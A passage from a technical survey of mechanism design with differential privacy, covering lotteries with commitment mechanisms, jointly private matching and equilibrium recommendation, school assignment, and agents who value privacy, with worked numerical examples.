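To make honesty strictly best, the planner must sometimes choose an alternative without regard to anyone's wishes. Suppose that a million residents are spread evenly over 11 points on a street, and the city uses the sharper version of the lottery to choose two school sites. With 3 per cent probability, the city runs the commitment mechanism, which puts the schools at neighbouring points. If these are at one end of the street, the average walk is 0.41 of the street's length instead of 0.14, possibly for decades.

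After a bad draw, both honest and dishonest residents may want the city to start again. If residents expect the city to carry out a bad draw only with probability r, the expected punishment is multiplied by r. To compensate, the city must use the commitment mechanism with higher probability, which raises the bound on the loss by a factor of 1/√r. With r = 1/2 the bound rises by 41 per cent, and with r = 0 the punishment disappears. A public draw or an independent body could make the threat more credible. The problem is also smaller for a firm that draws separately for each consumer, because each bad outcome then affects only one person.

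The exponential mechanism adds a risk of very bad outcomes because it gives every alternative some probability. But approximate truthfulness does not require privacy. Epasto and colleagues construct a rule that never picks an alternative more than δ below the best, and whose probabilities change only slightly when the values change slightly. A planner could use this rule in the lottery in place of the exponential mechanism, leaving the commitment mechanism as the only source of very bad outcomes.

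Any deliberate randomness may be unacceptable in some cases. Leung and Lui argue that a non-optimal choice may be unethical or unfair in a presidential election or in allocating kidneys for transplant. They show that a deterministic rule can be approximately truthful if each agent regards the others' types as random draws from suitable distributions. For example, suppose a project's value to each of 10,000 residents is uniform between −1 and 1, and the city builds it if the reported values add up to more than 0. A resident who values it at 0.5 but claims 1 changes the decision only if the others' total lies between −1 and −0.5. This happens with probability 0.0035, so she gains 0.0017 on average.

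Their result for this kind of project also allows for small coalitions and a constant fraction of agents who report arbitrarily, but with a weaker bound on the gain from misreporting, of order n^(−1/8). Unlike the lottery, the result depends on what agents believe. A resident who knows that the total is close to zero can gain much more by exaggerating.

### Agents who stay silent or walk away

Nissim and colleagues' model assumes that every agent takes part. If agents can leave after the draw, as when retraining candidates can stay at home, the gap can shrink. It falls to zero if, for some lie, leaving is at least as good for the agent as the honest reaction under every alternative that would punish that lie.

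Agents may also decline to report. Suppose the seller in the pricing example counts only the buyers who report and lets silent buyers choose whether to buy at the price it sets. A high-value buyer who stays silent multiplies the odds of the higher price by e^(−ε/4), and the commitment mechanism does not punish her. Every high-value buyer therefore does better by staying silent than by reporting honestly, while low-value buyers do best to report. The seller then receives reports only from low-value buyers and almost always charges 0.5 when it runs the exponential mechanism.

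The seller can discourage buyers from staying silent by refusing to sell to them whenever it runs the commitment mechanism. With μ = 0.1 and a coin toss between the two prices, a silent high-value buyer would lose 0.35 on average, seven times as much as one who lies. This works only if the seller can exclude people who did not report.

### Small incentives and unknown gaps

The lottery makes lying strictly worse than honesty, but often only slightly, so someone who ignores very small probabilities has no reason to be honest. In the school example, suppose that the street is one kilometre long and a resident claims to live 100 metres from her real address. She is punished only if the city runs the commitment mechanism and then draws the one placement in ten that separates the two addresses. Her lie therefore carries a 0.3 per cent chance of an extra 100-metre walk, which adds 30 centimetres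 to her average walk.

This punishment shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as does the planner's loss. Nissim and colleagues' criticism that McSherry and Talwar's agents have little reason to tell the truth therefore applies, in a weaker form, to their own mechanism. The city could strengthen the incentive by running the commitment mechanism more often. It would have to run it about 13 per cent of the time for the lie to leave the liar at least one metre worse off on average.

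The planner also needs values for d, γ and p̃. The objective determines d, and the planner chooses p̃, but γ depends on the agents' utilities. Underestimating γ is safe and only weakens the guarantee. For example, assuming a quarter of its true value doubles the sharper bound.

Overestimating the gap can give agents a reason to lie. With q = 2ε/(p̃γ), honesty remains best as long as the true gap is at least half the planner's estimate, because a liar gains at most ε under the exponential mechanism. A government that did not realise that retraining candidates could stay at home would estimate the gap at 1/3 instead of 1/6, which is the largest error this q allows. Roth's smaller q leaves no room for overestimating the gap.

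## Giving each agent a separate outcome: joint differential privacy

Some decisions consist of a separate outcome for each agent, such as a job, a route or a school place. The exponential mechanism cannot handle them because there are too many possible lists of outcomes. Ordinary differential privacy fails too, because an agent's report can hardly change her own outcome, as in the auction with half as many goods as bidders. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) proves that it fails even when nothing is scarce. If there are two goods with a copy of each for everyone, and each agent values one at 1 and the other at 0, a planner with a small ε can hardly do better than toss a coin for each agent.

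Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, proposed a weaker condition that limits only an agent's influence on what the others receive. Write M(b)₋ᵢ for the outcomes that mechanism M gives to everyone except agent i when the reports are b. The mechanism is *ε-jointly differentially private* if

Pr[M(b)₋ᵢ ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(b′)₋ᵢ ∈ B]

for every agent i, every two lists b and b′ that differ only in her report, and every set B of outcomes for the others. Her own outcome may depend on her report in any way. Because the condition covers the others' outcomes together, they learn little about her even if they all compare what they received. Most of the mechanisms below also add a tiny number δ to the right-hand side, which raises the possible gain from lying by about δ.

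Planners usually meet this condition by using ordinary differential privacy to compute a public signal, such as a list of prices. Each agent's outcome then depends only on the signal and her own report. Hsu and colleagues compare the signal to a message on a public billboard. Joint privacy follows because an agent's report can affect other agents' outcomes only through the signal. Roth's digital goods auction has this form, since a differentially private price and a bidder's own report determine whether she buys.

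### When joint privacy limits the gain from lying

Joint privacy alone gives nobody a reason to be honest. If a planner gave each student the school she ranked last, no student's report would affect anyone else's assignment, so the mechanism would be jointly private with ε = 0, but every student would want to reverse her list.

The planner must also give each agent the best outcome for her reported type, given the signal. As in Roth's auction, a lie can then help her only by changing the signal, so she gains at most ε if her utility lies between 0 and 1.

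Under ordinary differential privacy, an agent can gain or lose only a little by lying. Under joint differential privacy she can lose a lot, because if she wants one good and asks for the other, she gets the other. She may still be tempted by lies that leave her own outcome alone and shift the signal slightly in her favour.

### Recommending actions in large games

Kearns and colleagues apply joint privacy to a planner that cannot pay agents or restrict what they do. Each agent chooses an action, such as a route to work, and her utility depends on her own type and on everyone's actions. The planner can only ask agents for their types and recommend an action to each of them, and agents may refuse to take part.

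The planner wants the recommendations to form a *correlated equilibrium* of the game in which everyone knows everyone's type. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over lists of actions, one action per agent, under which each agent does best to follow her own recommendation if the others follow theirs. In an α-approximate correlated equilibrium, she can gain at most α by doing something else.

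The game must also be *λ-large*, meaning that a change in one agent's action changes any other agent's utility by at most λ, which is typically of order 1/n. An agent's action may affect her own utility by any amount.

Agents can manipulate the planner even in a large game. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, people go either to the beach or to the mountains, and nobody wants to go alone. If all go to the beach, beach lovers get 10 and mountain lovers get 5. If all go to the mountains, the payoffs are reversed. Both outcomes are equilibria. Now suppose that the planner sends everyone to the beach if fewer than half of those who report are beach lovers, and to the mountains otherwise. With 50 beach lovers and 51 mountain lovers, everyone goes to the beach. But if one mountain lover refuses to report, the planner sends the others to the mountains, and she gets 10 instead of 5 by joining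 them. Her own trip has little effect on anyone else, but her refusal to report changes which equilibrium the planner chooses for everyone.

Joint privacy limits this influence. If the recommendations are jointly private and form an α-approximate correlated equilibrium, an agent who expects the others to take part and follow their recommendations can gain at most about ε + δ + α by not doing so herself. Ignoring her recommendation gains her at most α, by the definition of the equilibrium. Refusing to report changes the distribution of the others' actions only slightly, which adds at most about ε + δ. This bound holds whatever the agents believe about one another's types.

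To compute such an equilibrium, the planner simulates many rounds of play. In each round, the simulated agents shift towards actions that would have served them better so far, and over time their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The planner adds random noise to the losses that guide these shifts. Since one agent changes the others' losses by at most λ, moderate noise is enough to hide her influence.

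When λ = 1/n and each agent has k actions, the error α is of order k^(3/2)/(ε√n), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε reduces the influence of each report but requires more noise. The best compromise leaves agents a possible gain of order

k^(3/4) / n^(1/4).

Without the constants and logarithms, this is about 0.18 for a million agents with ten actions each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound is useless for drivers in a city, who may have more possible routes than there are drivers. But their types are few, because a type is only a starting point and a destination. For such games, Kearns and colleagues give another algorithm whose bound is of order

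√(ln k) · (ln τ)^(3/4) / n^(1/4),

where τ is the number of types. A network with 1,000 junctions has about a million types, which makes (ln τ)^(3/4) only about 7. But this algorithm takes time exponential in n and k.

They also prove that for a fixed ε, no jointly private algorithm can achieve an α much below 1/√n for every large game, even with two actions. In the proof, some agents hold secret bits and act on them, while others do best by choosing actions that reveal how many bits in a certain group are 1. If the recommendations were too accurate, someone could work out the secret bits from these counts. The result applies only to private algorithms and does not rule out other ways to get agents to follow recommendations.

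### Agents who can misreport their types

Pai and Roth describe an early version of this mechanism as eliciting types truthfully, but in their 2013 paper Kearns and colleagues assume that the planner can verify every participant's type. For example, a navigation device can detect its user's location.

A small example shows why the assumption matters. Commuters want to travel together, and a street vendor wants to be on the same road as they are. The planner tosses one coin to send all the commuters by either the north road or the south road, and a separate coin to pick the vendor's road. The vendor's recommendation tells her nothing about where the commuters are, so she cannot improve on it, and the recommendations form a correlated equilibrium. They are also jointly private with ε = 0, because her report does not affect the commuters' recommendations. But if she claims to be a commuter,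 the planner recommends the commuters' road to her, and her chance of meeting them rises from one half to 1.

*Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) solves this problem by computing an approximate Nash equilibrium in which each agent's action is nearly best even if she knows what all the others will do. An agent who lies therefore gains little from what she learns from her recommendation. If the equilibrium is η-approximate and utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent can gain at most η + ε + δ by misreporting her type or ignoring the recommendation, plus a small term for the chance that the algorithm fails.

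They can compute such equilibria privately in *congestion games*, where agents choose among shared facilities, such as roads, and the cost of each facility depends on how many agents use it. The planner simulates drivers switching one at a time to better routes, which they choose using only noisy counts of the traffic on each road. After a driver has switched to her best route, many others must move before she can gain much by switching again, so she affects the counts only a few times and the planner can hide her influence with little noise. With m roads, honest reporting is an approximate ex-post Nash equilibrium, with an error of order m^(3/4)/n^(1/4) up to logarithms.

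For other large games they still require verified types, but they reduce the bound for agents with k actions to order √k/n^(1/4). For a million agents with ten actions each, this lowers the earlier figure from 0.18 to 0.1.

### Matching agents to goods

In a matching problem, the supply of each good is also limited. Suppose there are s copies of each good, each agent wants one good, and the planner wants to maximize total value. Hsu and colleagues adapt Kelso and Crawford's ascending auction, which the planner simulates using the agents' reported values.

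Every price starts at 0. Simulated agents who hold nothing take turns bidding on the good for which their value exceeds the price by the most. The s most recent bidders on a good hold its copies, so an agent loses her copy once s others have bid on that good after her. Its price rises by a small step after every s bids.

Each agent can work out the prices and what she holds from the number of bids on each good, so the planner publishes only these counts, with noise, as the billboard. It ends the auction when only a small fraction of the agents are still bidding, because an agent who bids many times takes more noise to hide. It also keeps some copies in reserve in case the noise leads it to give out too many.

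The planner uses the prices to find a matching with high total value. Suppose that each agent has the good that maximizes her value minus its price, and that every good with a positive price has run out. In any other matching, no agent's value minus price is larger. The prices of the assigned goods also add up to no more, because there are no more copies of the goods with positive prices to hand out. The total value therefore cannot be larger either.

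Hsu and colleagues' mechanism uses no payments, which weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose good A ends with a price of 0.5 and good B with a price of 0, and an agent values A at 1 and B at 0.8. The auction gives her B. If she claims that B is worthless to her, she gets A instead and is 0.2 better off, even if her report has no effect on the prices. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm gives up some incentive properties. If the planner charged the prices, each agent who was no longer bidding when the auction stopped would want the good it gave her, to within one price step. Honesty would then be approximately best for these agents, but the mechanism would require payments.

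### Why one copy of each good is not enough

Hsu and colleagues prove that the total value can come close to the maximum only if there are several copies of each good. A simplified version of their argument uses one copy each of two goods, L and R. Alice values one of them at 1 and the other at 0. Bob values L at 1/4 and R at 0. The allocation with the highest total value gives Bob L exactly when Alice wants R, so his outcome reveals her preference.

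Under joint privacy with a small ε, the planner must give Bob L with almost the same probability p whether Alice wants L or R. If she wants L, the planner loses 0.75p on average, because Bob sometimes gets L instead. If she wants R, the planner loses 0.25(1 − p), because L sometimes goes unused. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least about 0.19. A large market could consist of many such pairs, each with its own two goods, so the loss per agent need not shrink as the population grows.

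With s copies of each good, Hsu and colleagues replace Bob with s agents who each value one of the goods at 1/(4s). The planner then has to displace only one of these agents to serve Alice, so the possible loss is smaller. Hsu and colleagues show that s must be at least of order 1/√α to keep the loss per agent below α.

Their auction needs many more copies, of order 1/(α³ε) times powers of logarithms. The bound grows very slowly with the number of agents, but its constants are very large. For a million agents, ten goods, ε = 0.1 and a loss of at most 0.1 per agent with probability 99 per cent, it requires more than a trillion copies of each good. With a million copies of each, every agent could have her favourite without an auction. The theorem therefore shows how the required supply scales, but does not help a planner with a market of realistic size.

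Dinitz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Private Matching Kernels Through Local Decoding*, need less capacity but have a more modest goal. They match participants who have private lists of acceptable partners, and guarantee nearly half of the maximum number of matches if each participant can have on the order of (ln n)/ε partners. Their mechanism publishes a differentially private record, and each participant combines it with her own list to work out a shortlist. The mechanism hides each single relationship but does not address lying.

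### School places without payments

Admission thresholds can serve the same purpose as prices without payments. *Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2014) uses them to assign students to schools. Each school ranks the students by a score, such as an exam result. A matching is *stable* if no student and school both prefer each other to what they have. When schools make the offers, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's procedure finds the stable matching that is best for all schools, but students can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences.

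In the private version, every school starts with the highest possible threshold and lowers it while it has free places. Each simulated student moves to her favourite school whose threshold she meets. The planner uses noisy counts of the students at each school and publishes only the thresholds. Each student then gets her favourite school whose final threshold she meets.

Unlike a price, a threshold does not make a school less attractive to a student who meets it. An honest student therefore gets her favorite among the schools whose thresholds she meets, and a lie can help her only by changing the thresholds. Lying gains her at most ε + δ, whatever the others report and however strongly she prefers one school to another.

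The drawback is that each school must hold back some places to avoid taking too many students, so up to a fraction α of its places may stay empty even though some students would like them. Compared with the school-optimal stable matching, a school may have fewer students, but it prefers every student it gains to every student it loses. These guarantees require a capacity of order √m/(εα) at each of the m schools, up to logarithms. The constants are again very large. With 100 schools, 100,000 students and ε = 0.1, each school would have to hold back more than a billion places under the formula in the proof.

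Exchange without money is harder, because each agent brings a good as well as receiving one. *Private Pareto Optimal Exchange* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2014) studies markets such as kidney exchange, where nobody should end up with something she likes less than what she brought. Suppose that everyone with good B wants good A, and that all but one of the people with A want to keep it. Someone with B can get an A only if the remaining person gives hers up, so the trade reveals to the others that she prefers B. The paper proves that if a jointly private mechanism with a small ε never leaves anyone worse off than she started, then in some markets it misses trades that would benefit about half the agents and harm nobody.

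A jointly private solution is possible if the planner has a modest number of spare copies of each good, such as kidneys from donors who need none in return. Without spare copies, the planner can instead protect each agent only against other agents who do not share what they received. The fraction of agents who could do better at no one's expense is then of order 1/(εn) for a fixed number of kinds of good.

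### Recent work

In all these mechanisms, a central planner collects the reports. *Ensuring Truthfulness in Distributed Aggregative Optimization* (Chen, Egerstedt and Wang, 2025) instead has agents exchange noisy messages with their neighbours, without a central planner, until they settle on a joint plan. Each agent's cost depends on her own decision and on an average over all agents.

In the main example, the owners of electric cars schedule charging, and electricity costs more when demand is high. An owner who wants to charge after midnight can falsely claim that her household uses little electricity before midnight and a lot afterwards. The algorithm then moves other cars to the earlier hours, which makes electricity cheaper when she wants it. Adding suitable noise to the algorithm limits what any agent can gain by such a lie to a fixed amount, even if the algorithm runs forever. Under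 earlier methods of this kind, the guarantee weakened to nothing as the number of steps grew. Achieving this limit reduces accuracy, and honesty is still only approximately the best strategy.

Work from 2026 uses joint privacy mainly to protect information. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies how to give aid to the people who need it most. In one of its mechanisms, the administrator privately computes a welfare cut-off and gives aid to everyone below it. If people reported their own welfare, anyone above the cut-off could get aid by claiming to be poorer. Joint privacy does not prevent this because the administrator does not choose outcomes in each person's interest.

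Ordinary differential privacy remains useful when the planner cares more about fairness than high total value. *Differentially Private Multicolor Discrepancy and Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2026) protects the whole allocation and measures fairness by how many goods one would have to remove to end all envy.

### What the planner gives up

The lottery between the exponential and commitment mechanisms works for any d-sensitive objective with enough structure, while the jointly private mechanisms serve narrower aims. Hsu and colleagues maximise total value. They extend their auction to agents who want several goods, but only if raising some prices never makes an agent give up a good whose price has not changed. Without this condition, suitable prices may not exist. Kearns and colleagues guarantee only that agents play some approximate equilibrium, and the planner cannot choose which.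 They also argue that a mediator with strong guarantees for total welfare would need an infeasible amount of computation.

Honesty is not exactly optimal in any of these mechanisms either. The obvious remedy is to combine joint privacy with a commitment mechanism, but no published mechanism seems to do so. A planner who can only recommend actions cannot punish anyone, and Kearns and colleagues show that such a planner cannot implement exact equilibria in general.

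A planner who assigns school places has more power. Suppose there are m schools of equal size with enough places for everyone, and each student's values for any two schools differ by at least γ. Before running the private matching, the planner could select a fraction q ≤ 1/2 of the students at random and spread them evenly over all pairs of schools. Each selected student gets a place at whichever school in her pair she ranked higher, regardless of her score. The other students then go through the private matching for the remaining places.

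As with the retraining programmes, any false ranking reverses the order of at least one pair of schools. A selected student faces that pair with probability 2/(m(m − 1)), so lying costs her at least 2γ/(m(m − 1)) on average. A student who is not selected gains at most ε + δ by lying. Honesty is therefore strictly dominant if

q · 2γ/(m(m − 1)) ≥ ε + δ.

With ten schools, γ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the planner needs ε + δ to be at most about 0.0001, and the schools must be large enough for the matching to work at that level of privacy. One student in twenty would get a place regardless of her score, which would make the matching less stable. The guarantee also depends on γ, whereas the approximate guarantee of Kannan and colleagues holds no matter how close a student's values for two schools are.

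## Agents who also care about their privacy

The lottery between the exponential and commitment mechanisms uses differential privacy to limit agents' influence, but it does not keep their reports private. Suppose a city uses the sharper version of the lottery to place two schools for a million residents on a street with 11 possible addresses. With probability 0.03 it runs the commitment mechanism, which builds schools at two neighbouring addresses and sends each resident to the school nearest her reported address. If the schools go to 0.4 and 0.5, the assignments show which residents reported 0.4 or less.

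A resident who reports 0.4 has a 0.003 chance of being told to use a school at 0.4 when the other school is at 0.5, but a zero chance if she reports 0.5. Multiplying zero by e^ε cannot give 0.003, so the lottery is not differentially private for any ε. Chen and colleagues say that the lottery gives up differential privacy to get exact truthfulness, and Xiao attributes the loss to the restrictions on agents' reactions. The problem is worse for the flat owners who buy fire insurance, because the planner publishes all their reports.

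The commitment mechanism ignores the reports when it draws the sites, so the sites alone reveal little. If reactions are private, one resident's report affects the others only through a differentially private signal, and the lottery is jointly differentially private. This protects a resident only if nobody else learns which school she must use, but her neighbours can see where she goes.

### Exact truthfulness and privacy together

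A mechanism can be both exactly truthful and differentially private. Zhiyi Huang and Sampath Kannan showed in 2012 that adding payments to the exponential mechanism achieves this when the planner wants to maximise the sum of the agents' valuations.

Payments suit the exponential mechanism because it already maximises something. Let W(s) be the sum of the agents' reported valuations for alternative s, each between 0 and 1, so that the mechanism gives s the weight e^(εW(s)/2). For any probability distribution p over the alternatives, let H(p) be the average of −ln pₛ, which is larger when p is more spread out. The exponential mechanism's distribution is the one that maximises

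E[W] + (2/ε)·H(p).

The planner can therefore treat the second term as the valuation of an extra agent who likes randomness, and use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. Each real agent pays a fixed amount minus the others' expected valuations and minus (2/ε)·H(p). Her expected utility is then the expression above minus the fixed amount, so she wants the planner to maximise that expression using her true valuation.

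For example, suppose the other residents' reports leave clinic sites A and B exactly tied, with ε = 0.01. One more resident values A at 0.625 and B at 0.875. Her honest report raises the probability of B slightly above one half, which is worth 0.000078 to her, and with the usual choice of the fixed amount, she pays 0.000039. If she claims to live next door to B, her effect on the probability doubles and is worth 0.000156, but her payment also rises to 0.000156, so she gains nothing.

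Like other Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, Huang and Kannan's does not work for objectives such as revenue. Its payments also depend on agents' reports, so the planner must keep outsiders from seeing the exact payments. Xiao adds that the mechanism may take too long to compute.

Xiao's own method converts a truthful mechanism into one that is also differentially private, up to a tiny additive error δ. It needs no money if the original mechanism uses none. It assumes few types and an objective that depends only on how many agents have each type. The planner counts the reports of each type, adds a random number of fictitious agents to each count, and runs the original mechanism on the new counts.

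Honesty remains best because, for any draw of the noise, the fictitious agents are additional participants in a mechanism that is truthful whatever the others report. But the noise must never lower a count. If it removed five residents from an address where three live, and the planner rounded the negative result up to zero, an honest report from that address would have no effect, while a false report of living next door might still count. Xiao therefore adds between 0 and 2τ fictitious agents of each type, with τ large enough to hide any one report.

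For one school on a street with 11 possible addresses, building at the median address is truthful and optimal. With a privacy parameter of 0.2 and δ of one in a billion, τ is about 232. The theorem then limits the total extra walking to about 10,200 street lengths, or 0.01 per person for a million residents. The conversion could also start from the Proportional Mechanism for two schools, but the result would keep that mechanism's loss, which does not shrink as the population grows.

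### When leaked information has a cost

Even if a private mechanism is exactly truthful, an agent's incentive to be honest may be so small that a slight concern for privacy outweighs it. Xiao models this by subtracting a penalty for leaked information from each agent's utility. He assumes that the penalty is zero for an agent whose report does not depend on her type, and at least of order ε for an honest agent if ε is the mechanism's true privacy parameter.

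Xiao's example starts from the private median mechanism. Suppose the city also publishes the noisy counts of residents at each address for other agencies to use. This doesn't change the site, so the mechanism is still truthful in the ordinary sense, and the noise keeps the counts differentially private. But publishing the counts makes every honest resident lose at least order ε in privacy.

Now suppose everyone else lives at one end of the street. One report can then almost never move the median. With a million residents and ε = 0.1, the chance is below one in 10^3,000. A resident who puts any realistic value on privacy does better by claiming to live at that end, wherever she really lives.

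Xiao also proves a more general result about published summaries. If a summary lets outsiders accurately estimate a rich enough set of counts, it must leak a substantial amount about somebody, even if it is differentially private. A planner who publishes such a summary along with a decision that hardly depends on any single report cannot expect everyone to be honest.

The weak point is the assumption that an agent who ignores her type loses no privacy. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) criticises an earlier version of Xiao's measure with an example. Alice asks Bob whether he wants his sandwich on rye or wholewheat, and he is equally likely to prefer either. If he answers honestly, the measure counts one full bit of lost privacy. If he tosses a coin, it counts none. Alice hears each answer half the time in both cases, so she cannot tell whether he answered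 honestly or tossed a coin, and she will draw the same conclusions. Chen and colleagues agree that the privacy loss should depend on what observers believe about an agent's strategy, since observers do not see the strategy itself.

### Extending the lottery

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky give each agent i a privacy valuation vᵢ and assume only that her loss from leaked information is at most vᵢ·ε. Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth had earlier treated vᵢ·ε as the exact loss, a model that Pai and Roth call perhaps the simplest and most naive. Assuming only an upper limit is safer, because ε describes the worst case and an agent's actual loss may be much smaller.

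The planner publishes only the alternative and uses cryptography to hide the reports and each agent's reaction. The commitment mechanism can then punish a liar without revealing anything about her. A liar gains at most ε under the exponential mechanism and at most vᵢ·ε in privacy. In the notation used here, honesty is therefore dominant for every agent whose valuation is at most v_max if

q·p̃γ ≥ (1 + v_max)·ε.

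This resembles the condition for deterring groups of 1 + v_max agents. If everyone's valuation is below the limit, the expected loss is at most

2√(2(1 + v_max)d·ln|S|/(p̃γn)).

In the pricing example with μ = 0.1, a million buyers and a coin toss between the two prices, the bound is 0.0105 if buyers do not care about privacy. With v_max = 9, it rises to 0.033. The best ε is then about 0.00008, so the mechanism allows for buyers who would pay up to 0.00075, or 7.5p if the higher price is £100, to hide their reports.

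Some agents may value privacy more than this. No mechanism that uses the reports can satisfy agents who value privacy without limit, so the planner asks those whose valuations exceed v_max to report a fixed default type. They need not comply, and the guarantee holds whatever they report. Each of them lowers the bound on F by at most 2d/n, so if 1 per cent of the buyers report arbitrarily, the seller loses at most another 0.02.

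An agent's privacy valuation can be sensitive, since someone who cares a lot about privacy may have something to hide. The mechanism therefore protects the agent's type and valuation together. An agent who reports the default type looks like any other agent of that type. The published alternative is ε-differentially private for everyone, including agents with no incentive to be honest.

Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky let v_max grow with the population as n^α and assume that at most a fraction n^(−(1−α)) of agents have valuations above it. If valuations come from a distribution with finite variance, α = 1/3 is enough in a large population. For a million agents, v_max is then 100, and at most 100 agents (0.01 per cent) can have valuations above it. The average loss is of order n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms, and approaches order n^(−1/2) if very high valuations are rarer.

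Sometimes the planner does not need the commitment mechanism. In their example, a publisher wants to know which of its magazines is most popular, and sends each respondent a copy of the one she names. Respondents do not care about the poll's result. If getting the wrong magazine costs a respondent at least £1 and nobody's vᵢ exceeds £10, honesty is a dominant strategy for any ε below 0.1. With three magazines and ε just below 0.1, the probability that the exponential mechanism picks a magazine trailing the leader by 200 or more votes is at most about 0.0001.

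These results require no payments beyond the price of any good on sale, and they cover any d-sensitive objective that the lottery could already handle. Their main restriction is that reactions must be hidden. A publisher may be able to deliver an electronic magazine without learning which one it sent, but a city cannot hide which school a child attends.

### Counting the cost of each outcome

Chen and colleagues, working independently, make a stronger assumption about privacy and do not restrict agents' reactions. For each outcome, they compare its highest and lowest probabilities across agent i's possible reports, holding the others' reports fixed. They assume that if the ratio x of the highest to the lowest is close to 1, the outcome has little effect on the agent's utility through privacy. The effect is at most Fᵢ(x), where Fᵢ(x) goes to 0 as x goes to 1.

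An outcome with a ratio near 1 hardly changes what an observer believes about the agent. If the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible type changes by a factor of at most x. Agents in the model may also like being found out, for example when the information is flattering.

The first mechanism runs an election between two candidates, A and B. The planner draws a random whole number r with probability proportional to e^(−ε|r|) and elects A if A's lead over B is at least r. Suppose r and everyone else's votes are fixed. A voter's privacy cost depends on the outcome and not on her vote, so a lie that does not change the winner does not change her privacy cost either. A lie that does change the winner replaces her favourite with the other candidate, and changes her privacy cost by at most 2Fᵢ(e^ε). She is therefore honest if having her favourite win instead of the other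 candidate is worth more to her than 2Fᵢ(e^ε).

The condition should use e^(2ε), because switching one vote changes the lead by two, which makes the rule only 2ε-differentially private. Drawing r with ε/2 in place of ε in the exponent makes the original bound correct.

The argument works even in a landslide. Suppose A leads by 200 votes to 100 and ε = 0.1. One vote changes the result with probability about 5 in a million, so honesty has almost no expected benefit, but the expected difference in privacy cost is multiplied by the same probability. The argument would fail if lying could save a voter up to vᵢ·ε in privacy cost whatever the result, which is why the magazine poll rewards each respondent directly.

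The election uses no money, and ε does not have to shrink as the electorate grows. With ε = 0.1, the expected number of voters who get their favourite is less than two below the maximum, however many people vote. Voters also prefer voting to abstaining, because abstaining can only help the candidate they like less.

Chen and colleagues publish the winner but not the tally. If the tally were published, a voter who disliked what it revealed would have a reason to lie and nothing to offset it, because a lie can change the tally without changing the winner. Xiao's published counts create the same problem.

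The second mechanism chooses a site for one facility from a fixed set of possible addresses. It adds a random number k of fictitious residents to each address, with probability proportional to e^(−εk/2), and places the facility at the median resident's address. Adding one more fictitious resident at the chosen site keeps the median there when a real resident joins or leaves any address. This makes the mechanism exactly ε-differentially private, with much less noise than Xiao's version needs. For 11 addresses and ε = 0.2, the expected extra walking is at most about 105 street lengths in total, compared with 10,200 for Xiao's version.

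A lie that moves the median moves it at least one address further from the resident's home. Honesty is therefore best for the resident if the distance between neighbouring addresses is at least 2Fᵢ(e^ε). On this street, the harm to a resident's privacy must be at most 0.05 for every outcome. If Fᵢ(e^ε) is 5ε, the city must lower ε to 0.01, which raises the limit on extra walking to about 2,200 street lengths, or 0.0022 per person for a million residents. The condition becomes harder to meet as the possible addresses get closer together.

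The third mechanism chooses among any finite set of alternatives and uses payments. Each agent reports a value from 0 to M for each alternative, for example in whole pounds. The planner adds noise to the total reported value of each alternative, picks the alternative with the highest noisy total, and charges Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments based on the noisy totals.

Payments create a new risk for privacy, because the amount one agent must pay reveals something about the others' valuations. To let agents work out their payments, the planner publishes how far each alternative trails the winner, but only for those that trail by at most M. No other alternative can affect a payment. A lie is therefore at most about 2M times as likely to change only the published figures as it is to change the winner. Honesty is then best on average over the noise if

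2Fᵢ(e^ε)·|S|·(1 + 2M·e^(ε/|S|)) ≤ 1.

With three alternatives and values up to £10, an agent's privacy cost from each outcome must be at most about 0.8p. The planner can always meet this condition by choosing a small enough ε, but the noise can then reduce total welfare by an amount of order |S|²M/ε. This loss is a small share of total welfare only in a large population.

All three mechanisms are designed to maximise the agents' welfare, not counting privacy costs. They rely on rules that are already truthful, namely majority voting, the median and Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. A seller who wants revenue or a city that wants to place two schools cannot use them directly.

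Chen and colleagues also discuss cases that their assumption does not cover well. A job applicant can lose the job if a small change in an employer's beliefs moves her down one place in a ranking, although she seldom knows in advance where the cut-off lies. Types may also be correlated. An observer who knows that everyone in a precinct prefers the same candidate can almost certainly infer every voter's preference from the winner of a private election there. The model does not count this loss of privacy, because it measures only what a voter's own report adds when the others' reports are fixed.

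### Privacy without added noise

All the mechanisms so far add randomness, so they sometimes fail to choose the best alternative. Leung and Lui avoid this by assuming that agents' types are independent draws from a common distribution. An observer's uncertainty about the other agents' types then hides each report, even if the planner always picks the best alternative.

A mechanism is Bayesian differentially private if changing one agent's report changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ, where the randomness comes from the other agents' types. This must hold even if a stated number of the other agents report arbitrarily or the observer knows their types.

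Consider a voter in an election where each of the 10,000 other voters is equally likely to support any of the three candidates. Each candidate can expect about 3,333 of those other votes, typically give or take 47. Suppose the full tally gives B 3,380 votes and C 3,286. That tally is only 3,380/3,286, or about 1.03, times as likely if she supported B as if she supported C, so even the full tally reveals little about her vote.

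Leung and Lui prove a general result for mechanisms that depend only on how many agents fall into each of several groups. If every candidate can expect at least a constant fraction of the votes, electing the one with the most first choices is Bayesian differentially private with ε of order n^(−2/5) and an exponentially small δ. Groups of up to order n^(1/5) voters can gain at most order n^(−1/5) each by lying together, even if a constant fraction of the others vote arbitrarily. With a million voters, ignoring constants, a group of about 16 could gain at most about 0.06 each. The result also applies to a city that divides its map into blocks, counts the residents of each block and places several libraries by any rule based on those counts.

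These mechanisms use no payments and can always pick the best alternative given the reports, but they are only approximately truthful unless the planner can verify some of the reports. Leung and Lui leave privacy out of the agents' utilities, arguing that in many settings agents would be satisfied with differential privacy and would not lie to get more privacy. An agent who wants more may have a reason to lie, since honesty might not benefit her at all.

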